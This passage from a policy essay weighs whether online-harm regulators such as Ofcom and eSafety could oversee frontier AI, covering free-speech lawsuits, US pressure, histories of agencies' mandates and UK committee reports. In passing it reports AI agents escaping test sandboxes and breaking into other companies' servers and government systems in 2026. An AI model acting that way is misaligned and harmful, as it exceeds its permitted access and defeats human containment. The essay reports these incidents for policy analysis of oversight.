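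On 15 September 2026, Judge Rudolph Contreras ruled that Ofcom was immune from the suit by 4chan and Kiwi Farms because it was acting as a regulator, not engaging in commerce. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether American courts would enforce its fines, as Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*. He wrote that the forums wanted to use those courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". They can raise their objections again if Ofcom tries to collect. According to The Straits Times' *US court dismisses 4chan's case against Britain's media regulator*, an Ofcom spokesperson said the court had acknowledged its right to investigate breaches of British law, which is a generous reading of a decision about immunity.

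By then Ofcom had added £520,000 to the £26,000 that 4chan already owed, but it may be unable to collect the money. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs in October that companies had paid only two of the 11 fines under the Online Safety Act. Four of the fined sites now block British users, and three have changed nothing. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (Byrne, 2026), written by 4chan's lawyer, quotes Dawes accepting that if foreign courts got in the way, "we won’t be able to recover that money".

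Byrne calls this a defeat, which is more or less right in 4chan's case. But the case is a weaker guide to frontier AI, because Google and OpenAI have staff and paying customers in Britain. Companies with a British business have done worse against Ofcom. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its demands for data on content moderation, but a court found they had not shown that the requests were disproportionately burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. In Ireland, the High Court rejected Elon Musk's challenge to an investigation by the national media regulator, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026).

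X's long fight over eSafety's 2023 questions about child abuse material ended in much the same way. On 21 May 2026 X admitted breaking the law, and a judge imposed a penalty of A$650,000. He called the sum "near the maximum", according to Information Age's *X to pay $750,000 over Australian child safety failures*. eSafety's lawyer conceded that X's conduct had caused no loss but said withholding information "impedes a regulator when doing her work", according to Republic World's *Elon Musk’s X Loses Australia Child Protection Compliance Lawsuit*. An overseer of frontier AI would need courts to accept that argument, because a developer could hide a dangerous test result without yet having harmed anyone.

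eSafety lost in August, when it tried to apply its standard for messaging services to X. Caldron Pool's *X Wins Major Court Victory Against Australia’s eSafety Commissioner*, an article on a site hostile to the regulator, quotes the judge as saying that eSafety's reading would "effectively bypass the consultative industry-led model". X was already subject to the code for social media. The ruling limits how eSafety can stack one set of rules on another, but it does not find that the standard censored anyone.

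### Letters, subpoenas and visa bans

The US government has opposed these regulators more forcefully than the courts have. On 21 August 2025 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 13 technology companies about the DSA, the Online Safety Act and British demands for access to encrypted data, according to TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands* (2025). In the letter, he warned that a company might deceive American customers if it censored them to satisfy a foreign government, especially if it did not prominently tell them why. He added that applying a foreign country's speech rules to people outside that country might also be unfair. He asked each company to contact his office within a week to arrange a meeting.

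Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the 13 companies that received Ferguson's letter, but its theory could apply to them. If the AI Office persuaded a developer to make its chatbot refuse certain political questions, and the developer used the same version in America, Ferguson could object for the reasons in his letter. He would have much less reason to object if the AI Office demanded a more secure sandbox, since his letter complains about foreign governments that weaken security.

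The House Judiciary Committee, under its Republican chairman Jim Jordan, has investigated European rules more aggressively. It held a hearing, *Europe's Threat to American Speech and Innovation*, on 3 September 2025, and its staff published critical reports in July 2025 and February 2026. According to the summary reproduced in Malone's *House Report on EU Censorship and Election Interference*, the second report alleged that the Commission had spent a decade pressing platforms to change their worldwide moderation rules.

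The committee demanded documents from ten technology companies, including OpenAI. One exhibit is an email in which a Google employee discussed joining a voluntary EU group and added that "we don’t really have a choice". Ji quotes it in *Congress Subpoenaed the Censors. The Documents Confirm the Machine* and declares a personal interest, having been named in a report by a group that the committee also investigated. The email is decent evidence that a voluntary code can feel compulsory, as the EU's code for frontier models could too. It does not show that the Commission wanted Americans' posts removed in America.

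*Will a New Congress Ease the Pressure on Europe's Digital Regulations?* (Jahangir and Jackson, 2026) describes the committee's reports as "often untethered to facts" and says one included letters identifying nearly 30 EU officials and campaigners. Jordan will lose the chair and its subpoena power when Democrats take control of the House in January. His likely successor, Jamie Raskin, has opposed the campaign, but the White House still controls visas and most trade policy.

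In December 2025, the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans, accusing them of organising censorship of American platforms. Avaz's *Ko su pet osoba iz EU kojima su SAD zabranile ulazak* names them as Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DSA; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index; and Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate.

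Ahmed's case matters most for AI. His group ran the chatbot tests that Beeban Kidron cited in the House of Lords. In Dawn's *Tech campaigner decries US ‘punishment’ after visa sanctions* (2026), he says that the ban appears to punish research that includes "looking into AI platforms". He is a permanent US resident and has sued to stop the government from detaining him.

The bans grew out of a wider policy, which Judge James Boasberg suspended on 14 July 2026. According to *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers* (Tagliasacchi and Snyder, 2026), he found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment because it penalised people who favoured more moderation but not those who favoured less. Some foreign researchers had already narrowed their work or stopped speaking about it.

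The policy also covered people in compliance and trust and safety jobs, according to Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026). If a higher court revived the policy, moderators and investigators whom a British overseer had hired from Ofcom might be unable to get visas to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco.

### Nudification tools

xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudification raises the question of whether a government may restrict what an AI model can make. Minnesota's attorney general enforces the ban, but any of the four agencies could face the same question. The law prohibits companies from letting users create a realistic image of an identifiable person's intimate body part that the original photograph did not show. It passed by 132 votes to 1 in one chamber and 65 to 0 in the other.

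xAI sued on 27 July 2026. It does not dispute the state's interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent, but argues that creating images with its platform is protected speech, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology*. It also objects that a company would be liable even if the person depicted had agreed, or if filters that nearly always worked had failed once. The maximum penalty is $500,000 per image, so 100,000 images could cost $50 billion, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Minnesota Over New State Law* (2026) notes. The law's sponsor, Erin Maye Quade, answers that companies simply have to turn the function off.

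xAI's objections to the lack of an exception for consent or good safeguards seem stronger than its general claim about speech. A judge refused to block the law on 4 September, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months to sue, and did not discuss whether it was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On 2 October the appeals court suspended the law in a single sentence without reasons (CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*). Neither order settles whether a generated picture is speech.

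### Code, outputs and safety rules

American courts have considered whether computer code is protected speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, for which he needed an export licence. An appeals panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

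*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is more helpful to regulators. The court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did. People run a frontier model's weights and rarely read them, so a court could easily apply the same reasoning. A developer that wanted to publish its weights for other researchers to study would have a stronger claim to protection under *Bernstein*.

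Courts have said less about whether the text AI models write is protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case brought by the mother of a teenager who had died by suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties later agreed to settle, so no higher court reviewed her ruling. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choice of which posts to display as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether the same would be true if an AI system made the choice.

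These cases suggest that some rules for frontier AI would be much easier to defend than others. The ratings below are estimates because courts have not ruled on how such rules apply to a frontier model.

| Rule for a developer | Likely free-speech objection | Risk in a US court |
|---|---|---|
| Keep test agents off the open internet | The rule restricts research | Low |
| Protect model weights from thieves | Hardly any | Low |
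| Run hacking tests and report the results | The government is compelling speech | Moderate |
| Make the model refuse to explain how to build a biological weapon | The rule bans speech because of its content | High, though the government's reason is very strong |
| Get permission before publishing weights | The rule is a prior restraint | High |

The law is least certain on reporting duties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because those parts forced platforms to express views on controversial subjects. A duty to report how many agents escaped from a sandbox should be easier to defend, because the number is a fact. A duty to say whether a model threatens democracy would be closer to the California law.

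Most of the Hugging Face case would fall in the table's first row. OpenAI could hardly argue that its agents were expressing an opinion when they ran code on another company's servers. But even an overseer with no content-harm duties would sometimes have to judge speech. For example, the EU's code requires developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which means someone has to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation.

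### What polls measure

Polls show broad support for AI rules. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slowed, and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. 80% chose the rules, as did 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

Moderation divides the parties much more. In June 2023 the Pew Research Center asked 5,115 American adults whether the government should restrict false information online, even if this limited people's freedom to publish and read. Agreement was 70% among Democrats and 39% among Republicans, a gap of 31 points, compared with 9 in Gallup's poll. The polls' questions differ, and false information is more contentious than child abuse material. Still, a politician who wanted Republican voters to keep supporting frontier oversight would have a reason to separate it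 from anything that looked like moderation.

People can also support rules without trusting whoever enforces them. In an August 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults, 58% worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively.

In a 2025 survey of 3,513 UK residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. In July 2025, YouGov found that 69% of Britons supported the new age checks for pornography, but only 24% expected them to be effective. People may therefore support Ofcom's aims while doubting that its measures will work.

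Pew's spring 2025 survey of 25 countries gives a rough measure of trust in the Commission. A median of 53% of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States. None of these polls measured whether people would trust Ofcom, eSafety or the FTC with frontier models, and all of them predate the break-ins of 2026.

### Whether the conflict would follow

The argument against having online-safety regulators oversee frontier AI is that their reputation for censorship would carry over to that work. Ofcom would be sending notices about models' hacking abilities as well as demands to 4chan, and the recipient of either could ask American politicians for help. Two bills now before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would let Americans sue foreign bodies that Byrne calls censors. Whether a demand to test a model counted as censorship would depend on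 the final wording, but a company's lawyers would probably argue that it did. The British government seems to have seen this risk, since it told AISI in 2025 to stay away from bias and freedom of speech.

But AISI's narrower role, which does not include moderating content, has not protected it from American pressure. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models from British testers. Smith's objections to Britain's AI clause are mainly about scrutiny and access to American models, not speech. Even a new regulator with no record of restricting speech would face objections about trade, secrets and foreign control as soon as it delayed an American product.

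If conflict is likely anyway, experience with it is useful. Ofcom and eSafety staff have learned to write information demands that hold up in court, to persist through years of appeals, and to expect personal attacks. A new agency would probably lose a few cases while learning the same things. But much of this knowledge belongs to a fairly small number of lawyers and investigators, whom another body could hire without taking on Ofcom's dispute with 4chan.

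Free-speech objections probably do the most damage to the reputations of Ofcom, eSafety and the Commission, which need cooperation from companies and officials in the United States. The FTC's chairman, by contrast, has joined the campaign against foreign speech rules. A developer that shared his politics might welcome his oversight, but the developer's critics might not believe a favourable finding.

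## How regulators' mandates have grown, and when they have not

Legislators would have to decide whether to give an online-harm regulator responsibility for frontier AI, and a reputation for censorship would count against the regulator. Supporters can reply that regulators often start with a narrow job and end up with a much wider one. Several agencies, including eSafety, have grown this way, but others tried to grow and failed, or lost duties they already had.

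### The US drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. It began as the Bureau of Chemistry in the Department of Agriculture, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Pure Food and Drugs*. In 1906, after journalists and government chemists exposed dangerous food and fake cures, Congress banned adulterated or misleadingly labelled food and drugs. The bureau could act against a bad drug once it was on sale, but companies did not need permission to start selling a drug.

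The FDA asked for a complete revision of the law in 1933, but the bill was stuck in Congress for years. In 1937 a company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide, which killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* notes that the company had broken the law only by calling the product an "elixir", a name reserved for drugs containing alcohol. The next year Congress passed the new law, which required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it, although an application was approved automatically if the FDA did not act in time.

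In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, received an application for the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, which each time restarted the 60-day clock for automatic approval. Doctors abroad then linked the drug to severe birth defects. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1960, but his bill had stalled until the public learned about thalidomide in 1962, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. That October Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, and it ended automatic approval.

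Requiring drugmakers to prove that their drugs work was an odd response to thalidomide, because Frances Kelsey of the FDA had already kept the drug off the US market using the 1938 safety rule. But Senator Kefauver's bill, which contained the new requirement, was ready. Supporters of the 1938 law had likewise started writing it well before the elixir sulfanilamide poisonings that prompted Congress to pass it.

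The FDA also lacked the staff for its new duty. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review 4,000 drugs that the agency had approved on safety alone. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for several hundred more reviewers.

Smaller extensions of a regulator's mandate did not always need a famous disaster. The FDA's list of laws includes seven between 1938 and 1962, on subjects such as prescriptions, factory inspections, pesticide residues and food colourings. All seven concerned products the agency already knew.

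### The FTC, from competition to privacy

The FTC's original job was to stop unfair methods of competition. In 1931 the Supreme Court threw out an FTC order against the seller of a supposed obesity cure because harm to customers was not enough, and the agency had not shown that the advertising hurt the seller's competitors.

The Wheeler-Lea Act of 1938 expanded the FTC's mandate by banning "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", the phrase behind the agency's current AI investigation. It also gave the FTC more power over advertisements for food, drugs and cosmetics. The FDA's supporters had wanted the FDA to have that power, but legislators gave it to the FTC, which already dealt with advertising. In 1962 Congress moved prescription-drug advertising to the FDA, so an agency that gains responsibility for a related subject may later lose it.

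No single disaster led Congress to give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) responsibility for children's online privacy. In 1998 FTC staff surveyed 212 children's websites and found that 89% collected personal information. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act that October. The FTC had helped create demand for this new duty by measuring a problem that legislators had not measured.

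The FTC received few extra staff for the work. It employed the equivalent of 965 full-time staff in 1998 and 1,007 in 2001, far fewer than the 1,746 it had in 1979. Its appropriation rose faster over those three years, from $107 million to $147 million. For fiscal 2024 the FTC asked for a much larger budget, including an increase in its privacy programme from 79 to 103 staff, according to CDIA, a trade association for credit-reporting companies. Congress instead gave the agency slightly less than the year before.

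### Children's television advertising

In 1978 the FTC proposed banning all television advertising aimed at children too young to understand that someone was trying to sell them something. It also proposed banning advertisements to older children for the sugary foods most likely to damage their teeth. The agency appeared well qualified to do this, because it had 40 years' experience with advertising and, since 1975, a clear power to make industry-wide rules.

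Broadcasters, advertisers, and food and toy companies fought the FTC's proposed rule on children's advertising. Criticism also came from outside these industries, with the *Washington Post* calling the agency a "national nanny". Congress let the FTC's funding lapse in the spring of 1980, and the agency briefly closed. The FTC Improvements Act, passed that May, barred it from making a children's advertising rule on the ground that the advertising was unfair, and let Congress veto its future rules. The FTC dropped the proposal in 1981.

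By 1989 the FTC's staff had fallen to 894, about half the 1979 figure. Most of the fall came after 1981, when the Reagan administration wanted a smaller agency for reasons other than the advertising fight.

The dispute over cereal and toy commercials had its clearest lasting effect on the meaning of "unfair". In December 1980 the FTC tried to calm Congress by committing itself to what is now its three-part test of consumer injury, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. If the FTC brings an unfairness case over escaped AI agents, it will have to satisfy this test.

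### eSafety and Ofcom

Australia's commissioner started in 2015 with the power to have cyberbullying material aimed at a child taken down. It also took over the communications regulator's job of handling complaints about illegal online content. In 2017 parliament extended the office to all Australians and removed "Children's" from its title. At first this changed its educational and advisory work more than its powers, since an adult victim of bullying still could not get a removal order.

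The stronger powers followed in stages. Parliament added civil penalties for intimate-image abuse in 2018. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and within weeks the commissioner could issue notices about such violent material. The Online Safety Act 2021 combined these schemes in one law and added adult cyber abuse, industry codes and reporting duties. Most of the money came with the large funding increase of 2023.

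Ofcom is a weaker example of a narrow mandate that widened, because its mandate was never narrow. Parliament created it in 2003 by merging five regulators of telecoms, television, radio and spectrum. It took over regulation of postal services in 2011. In November 2020 it began regulating video-sharing platforms, including TikTok and OnlyFans, because Britain was implementing an EU directive.

Online safety was a much larger step. In January 2019 the family of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had taken her own life after seeing large amounts of self-harm material online, spoke publicly about her death. Ministers published their plans for a regulator that April and chose Ofcom the next year, citing its experience and a wish to avoid adding another body. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023, by which time nearly 350 people at Ofcom were working on online safety. Ofcom had paid for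 the preparation out of spectrum-licence income and would recover the cost from platforms through fees. This let it hire people before the duties began, an advantage the FTC did not have with children's privacy.

### Consumer finance and offshore drilling

After some crises, existing regulators lost their mandate. Before 2010, seven US agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers and bank customers. Bank supervisors also had to keep banks solvent, and these duties could conflict because a loan that was bad for the borrower could look profitable for the bank. The Federal Reserve could ban unfair mortgage practices from 1994 but did not issue broad rules until July 2008, after the housing crash had begun.

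In 2010 Congress moved most federal consumer protection in lending from older agencies to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The FTC kept its power over many nonbank lenders but shared it with the bureau. The older agencies lost much of their role despite their expertise, because legislators believed the supervisors had understood mortgages but done too little.

The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, had a similar problem. It leased seabed, collected the revenue and enforced safety rules. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and released nearly 5 million barrels of oil, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies separated after 2010 Gulf oil* (2026). The Interior Department soon split off revenue collection, and in 2011 it put leasing and safety in separate bureaus.

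A national commission concluded that the old agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling", according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reports that the commission's co-chairs thought the first reorganisation did not go far enough, because the new divisions still answered to the same senior official. The co-chairs also described the regulators as "consistently outmatched" by industry and wanted better pay for technical staff (KUNC, 2011). Splitting an agency does not by itself make its regulators a match for industry.

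Competing missions may also explain less than they seem to. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2017) challenges the common view that they caused the oil spill, the financial crisis and the Fukushima nuclear disaster. A 2008 inspector general's report about gifts, drugs and sex with oil company employees provided some of the most lurid evidence against the drilling regulator. The staff involved mostly marketed oil and gas that the government had received as royalties, and did not inspect rigs. But a second report, in May 2010, found that some inspectors in Louisiana had accepted gifts too.

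On 10 July 2026 the Trump administration put leasing and safety back together in a single Marine Minerals Administration. The order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, attributes the spill mainly to companies' operational failures. It promises both stronger safety and faster development, the combination that worried the commission. But it keeps revenue collection separate to avoid a conflict of interest, so the department has not abandoned all of its 2010 reasoning. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Both bureaus had already lost scores of staff (Northey and Stevenson 2026, *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*).

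The department could easily reverse the split because it had made the split by its own order. By contrast, Congress passed a statute in 1974 to divide the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A later administration could not undo that division by order alone.

### Why some agencies gained and others lost

In *Reputation and Power*, Carpenter (2010) argues that the FDA's reputation has been the main source of its power and also one of the limits on it. The agency has a reputation with several audiences, including Congress, the courts, drug companies, doctors and patients. They judge whether it gets results, protects people, has the necessary expertise and follows fair procedures. An agency can do well on one criterion and badly on another.

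Kelsey's work on thalidomide improved the FDA's reputation on all of the first three, because she had been right, the public could see whom she had protected, and her objections were scientific. In an earlier outline of the book, Carpenter adds that companies and doctors also fear the agency. It can keep a drug off the market, so it can influence their research long before it makes a decision.

The table compares the main cases. The entries on trust and expertise are judgements.

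| Case | Public crisis | Related expertise | Legislators' trust | New money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, 1938 | Yes | Yes | Fairly high | Unclear | Reviews safety before sale |
| FDA, 1962 | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Requires proof that drugs work |
| FTC, deception, 1938 | No single event | Yes | Fairly high | Unclear | Can protect consumers directly |
| FTC, children's privacy, 1998 | No | Some | Fairly high | Some, but few staff | Gains a new law to enforce |
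| eSafety, 2017 to 2021 | Yes, for some steps | Yes | High | Mostly afterwards | Covers adults and industry systems |
| Ofcom, 2023 | Yes | Some | High | Yes | Regulates online safety |
| FTC, children's advertising, 1978 to 1981 | No | Yes | Low | No | Congress blocks the rule |
| Bank supervisors, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Low | For the new bureau | Lose most consumer protection |
| Offshore drilling regulator, 2010 | Yes | Too little | Low | Not the deciding issue | Interior splits the agency |

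Every successful expansion was also authorised by statute. The FDA tried to expand without a new one in 1996, claiming that its existing law covered nicotine, but the Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, along with a separate centre and fees from tobacco companies. The 2009 expansion is probably a better model for frontier AI than eSafety's gradual growth, since tobacco, like frontier AI, was a new subject for the regulator and needed different specialists.

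Expertise appears in nearly every row, including those where the agency lost, so it cannot have decided the outcome. Trust fits the results much better, but it is easy to infer that Congress trusted an agency just because Congress rewarded it. A test of Carpenter's theory would therefore need evidence of trust from before the vote.

The crises suggest a slightly different and less circular explanation. Disasters helped agencies that had lacked the power to prevent them, like the FDA in 1937, or had used their power well, like the FDA over thalidomide, but hurt agencies that had the power and did little with it. Ofcom and eSafety lacked the power to prevent the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, because neither had powers over a developer's internal tests. But neither had spotted the danger, so they have nothing comparable to Kelsey's decision on thalidomide to show legislators.

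The kind of crisis also matters. The Grok scandal led British ministers to seek wider powers under the Online Safety Act, while the Medicare break-in led Australia to propose a new regulator instead of extending eSafety's mandate. Ministers in both countries seem to have looked for the agency whose work was closest to the harm, and regulating image abuse is not very similar to dealing with an AI agent that hacks.

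### What happens to the second mission

A legislature can give an agency a new duty that the agency then does very little to carry out. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, draws on economics to explain why. When two tasks compete for the same time and only one is easy to measure, officials have a reason to concentrate on the one they can show results for. This happens even if industry does not control the agency and its staff want to do both jobs. The problem is smaller if one task makes the other easier.

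Agency heads are not always eager to take on new work. In an example Biber takes from James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989), the FBI long preferred bank robberies and kidnappings to drug cases and organised crime, because they were easier to solve and prosecute and because drug work carried a greater risk of corruption and scandal. The Regulatory Review's *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (2012) summarises Wilson's view that executives try to protect an agency's independence as well as its territory and resources, and an unpopular new duty can threaten that independence.

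His longest example is the US Forest Service. Laws in 1960 and 1976 required it to look after wildlife and recreation as well as timber. But logging kept increasing through the late 1970s and 1980s, and the service was slow to collect information about the spotted owl, which depended on the old forests that companies were cutting down. Officials could count logs more easily than they could find owls. Many staff had also trained as foresters and saw timber as their real work.

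Biber himself raises the objection that the service may have been obeying the politicians who controlled its budget, since congressional committees and President Reagan were asking for more timber at the time. He answers that surveys and other evidence show the service's staff also favored timber. That seems right, but it is hard to say how much of the neglect each cause explains.

Inside a content-harm regulator, image complaints could crowd out frontier work, partly because work on images is easier to measure. Staff can report how many images platforms removed and how quickly. If no AI agent escapes in a given year, the minister cannot tell from that whether the evaluators did excellent work or none at all. The two teams could share a chatbot's risk assessment when both needed it, but they would compete for engineers who can both audit image filters and examine developers' sandboxes.

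Combining mandates does not always work badly. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, describes wide agreement that multiple mandates harm performance and examines many US agencies to find out why. Carrigan concludes that combined missions usually cause the most trouble when they create conflicts with a programme's targets. A regulator could reduce that risk by giving its frontier AI staff their own targets, such as completing a set number of independent tests, provided someone also checked the tests' quality.

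According to Biber, scholars most often suggest splitting the agency, but this remedy works poorly when the tasks overlap. Separate agencies for logging, mining and recreation in the same forest would constantly get in one another's way. He also describes arrangements in which a second agency comments on the first one's decisions or can block them. The second agency pursues the neglected goal because that goal is its main job.

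### The cases people forget

The FDA and Ofcom are well known partly because their mandates grew, so they are weak evidence of how often narrow mandates widen, a problem known as selection bias. Suppose legislators consider 50 proposals to extend regulators' powers and pass five. Someone who studied those regulators' present duties would find all five successes and might never learn of the other 45 proposals.

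Even agencies whose mandates grew had setbacks. The FTC asked Congress for a general online privacy law in 2000 and still did not have one 25 years later. In 1994 Congress limited the FDA's power over dietary supplements after a campaign by manufacturers and their customers. The two major expansions of the FDA's power over drugs came 24 years apart, so a supporter who predicted another one soon would have been wrong in most of the years between.

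A regulator can be abolished even after its mandate has grown. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate railways, later added pipelines and trucks to its remit, and abolished it in 1995. A regulator can also close because another agency takes over its work, as the UK postal regulator, Postcomm, did when Ofcom took over post in 2011.

A fair test of how often mandates grow would follow every regulator that had a narrow mandate in a given year, say 1970, including those that later closed or merged. It would also need to separate small additions to a familiar subject from moves into a new one. Most of the growth at the FDA and eSafety came from small additions. Frontier AI would be a new subject for any of the content-harm regulators, so their chances of being asked to oversee it are probably lower than the famous cases suggest.

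## Extending an existing regulator or creating a new one

Two British parliamentary committees recommended a new regulator in their autumn 2026 reports on AI oversight. Governments have at least two other options. They could make a content-harm regulator such as Ofcom responsible for frontier AI, or keep a technical institute such as AISI to advise existing regulators, which would handle any enforcement.

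### Two committees, two different regulators

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November. It argues that Britain will get the full economic benefit of AI only if people trust it, and that agents breaking out of tests and into government systems have damaged that trust. It describes five approaches to regulation and thinks Britain may need all of them:

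- targeted laws and rules for known risks;
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

The Online Safety Act already combines targeted rules with duties to prevent some harms, but it places them on services, not on model developers. The committee's summary mentions neither the Act nor Ofcom, so it gives no reason for passing over Ofcom. The committee does ask ministers to explain how existing and new laws will work together, and any answer would have to cover Ofcom.

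The table lists the ten gaps the committee identified. The right-hand column, which the committee did not write, gives the nearest provision in the law that Ofcom enforces.

| Gap in the UK's arrangements | Nearest provision for online safety |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Criminal offences that define illegal content |
| No legal power to get access to models | Remote viewing of tests on regulated services |
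| No independent check of safety claims | Skilled-person reports |
| Weak controls on training, internal use and containment | None |
| No proof of safety before release | Risk assessment before a significant change |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Duty to report child abuse material |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Court order against a service |
| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | None |
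| Poor liability and redress | Duty to handle users' complaints |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None specific to AI |

Ofcom has something comparable for seven of the ten, but all seven depend on illegal content or on a service that people in Britain use. The other three include containment, the main failure in the Hugging Face case.

The committee wants the regulator to be separate from AISI to protect the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on and its ability to hire talented people. But it also thinks cooperation is not enough. A company that helps voluntarily can still withhold a model, keep quiet about an incident or ignore a test result it disputes. According to the Society for Computers & Law (SCL), developers told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. The committee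 would require developers of designated high-risk systems to support their claims with evidence, and would have these systems reassessed after any material change in their capabilities, safeguards or use.

Keeping AISI separate from the regulator may protect its relationships with developers less than the committee hopes. A developer will probably speak more freely to a scientist who can't fine it, but the regulator will need AISI's findings, and the developer will know that. Parliament could limit what AISI passes on, but the regulator would then know less. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as already treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

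The other report is the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which focuses on discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions. Its examples include deepfake sexual images, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good cause. The committee found many regulators dealing with parts of the problem and nobody coordinating them. It also complained that large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

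Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights' 20 recommendations would put due-diligence duties on developers as well as those businesses. A single independent body would set codes of practice, act as the central contact for concerns about AI and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. The committee also wants to prohibit some kinds of AI after a public consultation on the details. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the prohibitions would cover developing very powerful systems such as artificial superintelligence.

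The two reports describe rather different bodies, though people often cite them together as support for "an AI regulator". One body would deal mostly with a handful of developers and their laboratories, while the other would also hear complaints from the public, such as from a shopper whom a facial-recognition camera had misidentified. If Parliament created a single body for both jobs, these complaints could crowd out its frontier work, as they might inside Ofcom.

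### The government's replies

British policy has favoured existing regulators for some time. The Conservative government's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, argued that a new cross-sector regulator would cause confusion and probably conflict with the existing ones. In 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee agreed with the sectoral approach in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. By July 2025 the committee, with new members after an election, was calling the Online Safety Act "already out of date" on generative AI. The government was still resisting the committee's calls for reform in May 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026).

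The Labour government has kept most of the earlier approach. In a December 2025 debate, Narayan, the AI minister, defended regulating the vast majority of AI at the point of use. He also promoted an "AI growth lab", in which regulators would relax particular rules so that companies could test new products under supervision (Parallel Parliament, 2025). In June 2026 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for AI legislation, raised the subject in the Lords. Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, stressed AI's benefits and the need to use it securely (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

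Those statements came before the summer's break-ins and a change of prime minister. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

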